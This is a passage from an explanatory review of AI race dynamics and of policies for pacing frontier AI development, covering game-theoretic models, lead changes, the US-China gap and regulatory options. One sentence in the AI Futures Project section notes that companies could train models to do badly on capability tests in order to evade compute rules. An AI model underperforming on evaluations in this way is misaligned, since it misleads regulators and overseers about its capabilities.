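The companies in Gan's model choose their speed only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for failing to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum of one. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than one. Whenever the more advanced company's capability exceeds the level of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

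Their results are easiest to see when the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both companies keep pace with safety instead of racing, capability grows more slowly by 1 − g, and their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing is better for both if the hazard it avoids is larger than this. But a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, namely (1 − g)α, because its rival gains on it. There are therefore two thresholds:

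- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing at full speed regardless of risk can't.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between those thresholds, each company races or paces depending on which it expects its rival to do. Both prefer pacing, so a credible agreement could move them from racing to pacing without fines. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But if a leader is already far ahead of safety, it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

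Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a company's progress only after a lag, when it releases its models, a company that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before anyone reacts. In the example above, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. Companies that fear disaster less therefore need much faster disclosure to keep an agreement going. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators based inside the companies could provide it.

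This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives a team a reason to cut safety. When companies can respond to each other, information lets them detect cheating early, and the threat of a renewed race deters it. Frontier AI companies release models every few months and adjust their plans in between, so the version in which companies can respond describes them better. But each company also has unreleased AI models that its rivals can't see.

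### What decides whether competition speeds development

All these models take the companies' resources as given, but whether competition speeds up development depends heavily on where those resources come from. If chips are scarce, an extra company takes some of its compute from the others. If three companies split the available compute equally and each uses 50% of its share for research, each has as much research compute as a merged company that uses 17% of the total. Competition then moves the frontier faster only if the merged company would use less than 17% for research. In Gan's model it would use 0.06%, so competition is faster. A real monopolist with paying customers might well use more than 17%, in which case merging the three could speed up development. On the other hand, rivalry may attract investment that a monopolist would not have sought, which would favour competition.

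The value of a head start matters almost as much. If *k* were half as large, Gan's takeoff period would last 29 months instead of 18, and if it were twice as large, it would last less than 15. Leading companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, which suggests that a lead doesn't stay valuable for long. That could change once AI does much of the research, because a company with a better model would then improve it faster.

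Companies' beliefs about danger also affect the pace. A company that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or that more time would not make its systems safer, has no safety reason to slow down, whether or not it has rivals. Companies that do take the danger seriously can respond to the same hazard by racing or by slowing down together, depending on whether they can see what their rivals are doing in time to respond.

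A good test would track how a company's research share changes when a rival catches up or falls behind, but the public data are too sparse for this. Anthropic's research share appears to have risen since early 2025. Tougher competition would explain the increase, but so would AI systems that gave the company's researchers more experiments worth running.

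## How companies and states respond to rivals in practice

Most of the public evidence on how companies react to rivals comes from release dates, leaked memos, the length of testing periods and written policies. Much of it could equally well be explained by companies reacting to each other or by all of them following the same trend.

### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with each lead lasting a median of about seven weeks.

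This count, from mid-2026, is of models rather than companies, so OpenAI adds to it whenever it beats its own previous model. Epoch AI's scores from June 2026 give these leaders since GPT-5:

| Date | New leader | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
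| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

Only two of these six changes were between companies. Google led for 23 days and OpenAI for the rest of the period. Even this order depends on tiny differences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower, but each model's uncertainty interval is more than ten points wide.

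Frequent changes in the lead show that the contest is close, but not that the companies react to each other. Two companies that improved at the same pace without looking at each other's work would also keep swapping the lead.

Clusters of releases are weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models within 12 days in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so on the same day in February 2026. Epoch AI lists seven release dates for OpenAI's main models and nine for Anthropic's between August 2025 and June 2026, a period of about 220 weekdays. If the dates were random, the expected number of shared dates would be 7 × 9 / 220, or 0.29, and the chance of at least one would be about one in four. OpenAI's preference for Thursdays makes a coincidence slightly more likely. The February announcements came minutes apart, which looks deliberate, but moving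 an announcement by a few hours affects publicity rather than the pace of research.

### Reactions inside companies

OpenAI's "code red" is better evidence of a company reacting to a rival. In early December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, chief executive Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported that he delayed work on advertising, a personal assistant, and agents for shopping and health. The order changed the direction of OpenAI's work by moving people from new products to its main one.

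The code red's effect on pace is less clear. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, too soon for OpenAI to have planned and trained it in response to Google. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing it that week. At most, the code red probably sped up the final stage of work on the model.

Shorter testing times could also be a reaction to rivals. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Companies also release models more often now, and a model that differs less from its predecessor may need less testing. Separating these explanations would require knowing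 whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release a model. Even if rivalry is the cause, shorter testing saves time only once, unless the company also uses the model it finished sooner to speed up its research.

Some companies have stated in advance how they may respond to rivals. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. These clauses are direct evidence that the companies intend to take rivals into account, but they are not evidence that either company has relaxed a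 safeguard for this reason.

### When a trailing state cuts corners

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to use a powerful new system before they understand its risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can wait, or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A version at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a version one level below does so with a lower probability, δ₁, but a state at level 3 runs no risk. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by *e*, which measures the enmity between the two states and lies between 0 and 1.

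A simplified calculation shows why a trailing state might gamble. Suppose that it is at level 1 and expects to lose if it waits. Let *q* be the chance that deploying its crude version ends the race, in either victory or disaster. Deploying then avoids the loss *e* with probability *q* and costs 1 with probability δ₀, so the state gambles if

q · e > δ₀.

If it instead draws level with its rival at level 2, it can deploy an equally capable version at the lower risk δ₁. It also has an even chance of winning if it waits, so it deploys only if

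q · e / 2 > δ₁.

With δ₀ at 11%, δ₁ at 1% and *q* at 30%, the trailing state gambles if *e* is above 0.37, and level states deploy the safer version if *e* is above 0.07. The full model has the same pattern under a range of conditions. When enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. At moderate enmity, the trailing state waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. At high enmity, a trailing state with a reasonable chance of success cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster.

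Partial improvements in safety can make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and neither does if the risk is above about 20%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge grows at the same rate regardless of how much the states spend on research. Their model therefore covers how early a state uses a risky system, but not how fast it develops one.

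### When both states speed up

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) wrote *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* for RAND, an American research organisation. The paper models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated speed of development. The first to build AGI gets a benefit *A* and the other gets *B*. A country at the baseline speed beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from the greater danger.

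Accelerating while the other country holds back raises the chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs *c*. If

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the countries face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

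If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the threshold is 12. When *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had held back. When *c* is 20, each country will hold back if the other does, but accelerate if the other accelerates.

Mutual acceleration stays stable however large *c* is, because the harm is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that joins an accelerating rival therefore adds no danger, and holding back alone never leaves it better off. If a second accelerating country added further harm of more than 12 to each side, restraint would be the better response even to a rival that accelerated.

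In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn interim returns until it does. Let *p* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, *C* a country's interim return when both hold back, and *F* its return when it alone accelerates. If each country commits to one path, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Faster AI development currently tends to bring in more revenue, so *F* is probably larger than *C*. In the example above, if *F* exceeds *C* by 1 and *p* is 0.9, the cost of acceleration must be above 21, rather than 12, for restraint to hold. Countries that can change course and detect cheating can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threat works when AGI is far off and countries are better off in the meantime if both hold back than if both accelerate.

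### When a lead becomes permanent

The value of being first depends on how long a lead lasts. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, models a leading and a following economy that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The most important equation is

growth of the quality gap = φ + λ · (quality gap) + β · (deployment gap).

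Here φ is the leader's temporary head start, and β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely. If λ is negative, imitation and the spread of knowledge shrink the gap. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve faster, which widens the gap further. A lead can also become entrenched because better AI spreads faster through the economy and because higher income pays for more hardware.

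Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The economies were on course to converge in 20–24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

These shares can't be read as probabilities because they depend on the range chosen for λ. The simulations drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ, 1,942 (78%) ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ. The result therefore depends mainly on whether a technological lead reinforces itself, which is assumed in the model rather than estimated.

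The length of the head start matters less. Where capital adjusts quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raises the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but hardly changes how often the economies converge.

A follower's late response is also far more likely to work when λ is negative. In one test, the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to slow the leader's research and hardware build-up. A medium-strength effort prevents a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases with a negative λ, but in only 6% with a positive one. The analysis assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it, so it leaves out the danger that might make a country want to slow down.

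### How far China trails

Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap appears little changed in scores from June 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, about eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. American models had first passed Qwen's score six months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro.

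Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail by a similar number of points. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. The strongest open-weight models in the June scores are Chinese, and an American company's rivals can build on them too.

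The true gap between American and Chinese models may be larger than the measured one, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released and Chinese developers may tune their models more closely to public benchmarks. But the measured gap has not steadily widened, as it would if leads in AI were already helping the leaders pull further ahead. This is only limited reassurance, because the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic began only in late 2025.

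### The race as an argument against rules

American officials often cite the race with China as a reason to avoid rules or pauses. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Two months earlier, when an interviewer asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the government would call for a pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

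Chinese officials have emphasized control more in their international speeches. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, and he warned against disorderly competition between countries. Such statements are weak evidence of what China would do. A country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down, so it has reason to praise restraint whether or not it plans to hold back.

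The two governments may also want different things from AI. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States focuses more on building frontier models and China more on using them widely. A country that can get most of the benefit by adopting a rival's technology has less reason to accelerate, because *B* is close to *A*.

Vance's worry fits the RAND model, in which a country should always accelerate if its rival will. But he also assumes that China would keep its current pace if the United States slowed down.

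### Would a US slowdown give China the lead?

Chinese developers may owe part of their speed to American models. They can read American research and study American products. They can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or steal a model's parameters or the methods behind it. If these shortcuts matter a lot, slower progress at the American frontier would slow China as well.

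A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that Chinese models gain *h* points a year through their developers' own work, plus *s* points for every point by which they trail:

Chinese pace = h + s · gap.

With a steady gap of eight points and both countries gaining 14 points a year, h + 8s must equal 14. The table shows what happens if American progress then falls to 7 points a year and *h* and *s* stay the same:

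| Chinese pace without American help (*h*) | Strength of learning (*s*) | Result of the US slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | China catches up in about 14 months |
| 10 | 0.5 | China catches up in about 20 months |
| 4 | 1.25 | The gap narrows to 2.4 points, and China slows to 7 points a year |

China takes the lead only if it can advance faster on its own than the slowed American frontier does. In the last case China never takes the lead, but the American lead still shrinks by more than two thirds. Both sides of the argument could therefore be partly right, because a mild US slowdown might keep a smaller lead, while a complete halt would let China pass at any positive *h*.

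There is good evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek denied deliberate distillation but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. This evidence doesn't show how much slower these companies' progress would have been without the American models' output. Their progress also depends on their researchers and on the chips they can get, which US export controls restrict.

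Distillation, the shortcut that American companies complain about most, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer could measure how much compute it saves by training two copies of the same model, one with those answers and one without, and calculating how much extra compute the second needs to reach the same score. The experiment would not measure the benefit of theft or of ideas learned from published research.

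American developers have restricted some of their strongest cybersecurity models to approved customers, which offers a broader test of whether access to American models helps Chinese developers keep up. If Chinese models fell further behind in cybersecurity than in fields where the best American models are openly sold, that would suggest that access does help. The comparison would have to account for two other possibilities: Chinese developers may put less effort into cybersecurity, and they may use unauthorised accounts to get around the restrictions.

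Past changes in the gap also give some evidence of how much Chinese developers learn from the leader. If they learn a lot, their models should have caught up faster when they were 14 months behind than when they were four months behind. But there are so few frontier models that one unusually good or late release could produce the same pattern.

The effect of a slowdown on the American lead also depends on its form. If American companies slowed their research but kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could go on learning from those models until they caught up. If the companies instead continued their research but stopped releasing new models, rivals would have no new answers to copy while the unreleased models kept improving. Stolen parameters would then be more valuable to a rival, and the American lead would depend more on security.

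## How rules can slow or steer development

Governments can slow or redirect AI developers in their own countries without waiting for a rival country to agree. How a rule works depends on which part of a company's decision it changes.

### Four ways a rule reaches a developer

A rule such as a levy on compute can raise the cost of each unit of development. Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of research compute *x*, as in Gan's race model, and that a company maximises v√x − cx, where *v* is the value of speed and *c* the price of compute. Its research speed is v/(2c). A levy that raises *c* by 10% cuts research compute by 17% and speed by 9%. Profit also falls by 9%, which keeps out a newcomer that could otherwise barely cover its start-up costs. The levy also steers research towards methods that need less compute. A levy on capability research alone would favour safety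 research instead.

A gate is a test or licence that a system must pass before its developer may release or use it. If the gate covers only release, research continues and the public frontier is set back only once. If it also covers the company's own use of a model, it slows every round of AI-assisted research. Gates also steer development, because developers will work on whatever the test measures. The cost of a gate is largely fixed, so it burdens small companies most. A $20 million evaluation would be about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, but a fifth of a start-up's funds if it had $100 million.

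A cap limits an input directly, but it has no effect until developers would otherwise exceed it. In the square-root model, a cap that halves research compute cuts speed by 29%. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one way to enforce such a limit. The parties set a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, list the chips that count towards it, and verify all compute above that level. Developers under a compute cap can still find better algorithms, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that also restricts capability research. A cap on each company helps small entrants catch up because they are too small to reach it, whereas a cap on the whole industry protects incumbents if the government allocates permits by past use.

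Liability changes who pays for harm. It favours safer products over faster ones, but it slows development only to the extent that a company expects to cause harm and to pay for it. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so it has reason to ignore the rest. New companies with little funding have even less to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer can monitor a developer and charge more for carelessness. But an insured company also pays less for the harm its carelessness causes, so insurance reduces harm only if the monitoring outweighs this effect. Trout favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did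 not fund the research but could gain from such a mandate.

### How much slowing is worthwhile

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model explains why society might adopt a powerful technology slowly while it is still learning about the harm. A simplified version has one condition. Let *b* be what a sector gains from a year of use, *p* the chance that the technology is dangerous, *q* the chance that a dangerous technology reveals itself within a year, and *D* the irreversible damage if the sector has already adopted it. Waiting a year pays if

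p · q · D > b.

With *b* at 1, *p* at 10%, *q* at 30% and *D* at 50, the left side is 1.5, which is more than *b*, so the sector waits. A year without harm lowers *p* to 7.2% and the left side to 1.08, which is still too high. A second such year lowers the left side to 0.77, and the sector adopts. If *D* were only 20, the sector would adopt at once. The best policy is therefore gradual, starts with the uses that could do least damage, and steers development towards them. In the full model, if damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

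The argument for slowing down is weaker if people learn about the danger only through use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption in a 2025 model by another economist, Joshua Gans.

Charles Jones's 2024 model asks how long society should let AI advance if it might cause human extinction. Consumption grows at rate *g* while AI advances, and each year carries a risk δ of extinction. If stopping ends both, it is worth continuing as long as

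g > δ · v,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is about 6 in the United States and rises with income, because extra consumption becomes less valuable compared with staying alive. With *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the well-being gained from extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same well-being, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If well-being levels off faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1 in the standard formula), society should stop after four and a half years and accept a risk of only 4%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to slow down. AI that also prevented ordinary deaths would justify more risk, because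 it would add years of life as well as consumption.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

A rule can also fail because companies adjust to it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, then the generalist invests, then the specialist. The two companies share the revenue.

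In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. The generalist's safety level is β₀ and the final one β₁, so their payoffs are

generalist: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

| Minimum safety | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
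| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, final safety in this example is 0.5. A standard of 0.4 for the specialist reduces final safety by a fifth, even though the product already exceeded that standard. The generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. Any specialist standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way.

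A strict standard for the specialist alone raises safety, but it lets the generalist take all the profit. If the standard is set above 2, neither company can profit from the product, so nobody builds it. Standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so unless a rule requires it. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

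Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak standard that backfires if costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A standard can backfire only if it is at or below the safety level the market already provides, and only if it doesn't apply to the generalist alone. However, their main analysis has just one generalist and one specialist. A generalist that had to compete for specialists might lose them if it cut its own safety work. The model also doesn't include calendar time, so it covers the direction of development but not its pace.

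### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to pace AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four domestic rules. It describes them as tentative and suggests starting with the simplest.

A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones, needs the least preparation. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. A pause has its full effect whenever the government imposes it. Companies could evade part of it by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

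One proposal would slow capability research without stopping it by requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for other uses. In the main example, at least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would therefore reveal its findings to rivals. Companies might also try to get around the limit by paying an outside firm to generate training data with their models and buying the data back, or by training on their customers' conversations. The proposal bans both. If the government adjusted the shares according to measured capability, companies could train models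 to do badly on the capability tests.

One proposed rule would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. This would slow development most when models are so capable that each new one would otherwise speed up research considerably. If AI adds little to research, the rule would slow companies little, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it. The rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. If testing and safety work were exempt, companies could relabel other research to fit those exceptions.

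The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on assessed risk, for example a 1% existential risk per company per month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then move fast while the danger was low, and would have a reason to choose safer designs as well as to slow down. The ceiling would have the most effect late in development, when the danger is greatest. Companies could evade it by persuading assessors that their systems are safe, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Either kind of misuse would be hard to prove because the risk estimates are judgements.

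Gan's takeoff model can show roughly when the first three rules slow development. The equations, which are those of the race model, give these times for the lower and upper halves of the capability scale:

| Rule | Lower half (months) | Upper half (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| 12-month pause at the start | 21.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| 12-month pause at the halfway point | 15.1 | 13.5 | 28.6 |
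| Minimum compute shares | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Nine-month limit on research models | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

The row for minimum shares uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that safety work advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would. Under this assumption, more than 90% of the delay comes in the lower half. The limit on research models causes a shorter delay overall but doubles the length of the upper half.

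A one-year pause at the start delays the end by only about five months. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so research restarts with four times as much compute and runs twice as fast. The pause even makes the upper half shorter than it would otherwise have been. To prevent this speedup, a government would have to limit research after the pause too, or stop companies from accumulating chips during it.

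### Promising both safety and a deadline

A government may want to promise that risk will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall too far behind a rival's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that both promises depend on how much risk each month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

In the paper's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if there were no safety research. Removing that much danger would take at least 17.2 months of safety research using all the compute. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no timetable can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

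Gan's best-performing timetable puts all compute into safety research for a year and then starts development. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. Capability rises exactly as it would have without the delay, but a year later. The timetable keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe in the scenario is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

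Much of this loss falls on customers, who get no service until development finishes at month 30 and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of preparation is enough, and customers lose about 4%.

Rules that fix compute shares give predictable dates, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. A risk ceiling limits the risk, but the length of the delay depends on how well that research works. A government that fears a rival might therefore prefer fixed shares, while one that fears an accident might prefer a ceiling.

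Gan and the AI Futures Project also differ on when delay is most useful. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety work is most valuable at the start, because what researchers learn early protects every later model. Done then, it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later is clearly better only if safety research becomes much more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after nine months, but even then the better date lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

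### When a rival country keeps going

Both promises assume the rival will catch up at a fixed time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models the rival as a second country that does its own research and also learns from the leader. The rival starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six.

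The rival country also affects which domestic rules are safe. If it keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a limit on research models lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. This is because both rules slow the leader late in the race, when the rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The late slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants could therefore backfire unless other countries join in.

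If both countries pause, each must be able to respond before the other gains much from cheating. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research advances faster the longer the pause has lasted. After a two-year pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, instead of 12. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Gan finds that the agreement can hold as long as this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

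In the main example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't hold even at the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

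These dates depend on assumptions about national payoffs and monitoring costs, but the mechanism doesn't require those exact numbers. The AI Futures Project's international plan includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these examples allow. Growing compute shortens the response time, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips could last longer.

### Cutting risk without slowing capability

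Safety rules need not slow progress if the compute for safety work is diverted from serving customers. In Gan's paper on compute allocation, capability research keeps its share, so every milestone arrives on its original date. Customers give up services worth about two months of their average use during the takeoff. With most of the extra safety work done early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would reduce either risk by less than one additional percentage point.

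Modest safety requirements slow development only slightly, even if the compute for them comes from capability research. In the model, doubling the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% by cutting capability research from 50% to 45% would delay the end of the 18-month takeoff by about 18 days and speed up safety learning by 21%.

Gan finds that whether safety work should take compute from customers or from research depends mainly on how much customers gain when development finishes. If they can immediately use the compute that research no longer needs, delay hurts them a lot, and they do better to give up some of their own compute for safety. If they can't use it, slowing research hurts them less. The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses, because a small cut to a large research budget causes little delay. Research becomes the better source when it uses about 64% of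 compute. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, so by this measure some of the compute for its safety work should come from research.

Taking compute from customers may also slow development, because a company that turns customers away has less money for its next data centre. Gan leaves this out by assuming that compute grows at the same rate whatever companies earn. On the other hand, some safety research also makes models more capable, so a rule requiring more safety research could speed up development and leave the government with less extra time for safety than it had planned.

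## What rules have done so far

The most careful measurements of how rules affect innovation come from studies of French manufacturers, phone apps and European start-ups. In frontier AI, the evidence comes from export controls, late product launches and paused data centres, where the effect of a rule is harder to separate from other influences.

### French firms just below 50 employees

French labour law becomes much stricter once a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how regulation affects research in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). They matched patents to tax records for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007, all of which started with 10 to 100 employees.

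The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, but dips just below 50 employees. The dip alone proves little, because firms near the threshold may differ in other ways. A second test, closer to a natural experiment, compares how 20,640 exporting manufacturers of different sizes in the same industry reacted when foreign demand for their products changed. When a firm's market grew by 10%, its patents usually rose by about 1.1% two years later, but there was no rise among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

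Aghion and colleagues fit a growth model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and lower total innovation by 5.7%, which would cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This estimate is less certain than the result near the threshold, because most firms are far from it and the researchers had to extrapolate. They also found a decline only in incremental patents, not in frequently cited or highly novel ones, possibly because a firm crossing the threshold wants a gain large enough to justify the cost.

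Frontier developers passed 50 employees long ago, so this incentive to stay small doesn't affect them. The compute thresholds in some AI laws are a closer parallel. A developer that planned a training run slightly above the limit might shrink it to avoid the extra duties. A smaller company might keep doing this, but a frontier company could hardly do so for long, because the compute used in leading runs grows fivefold a year. The finding about radical patents also suggests that compliance costs would reduce work on minor products before they affected the next large model.

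### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Much of the research on its side effects concerns small technology firms.

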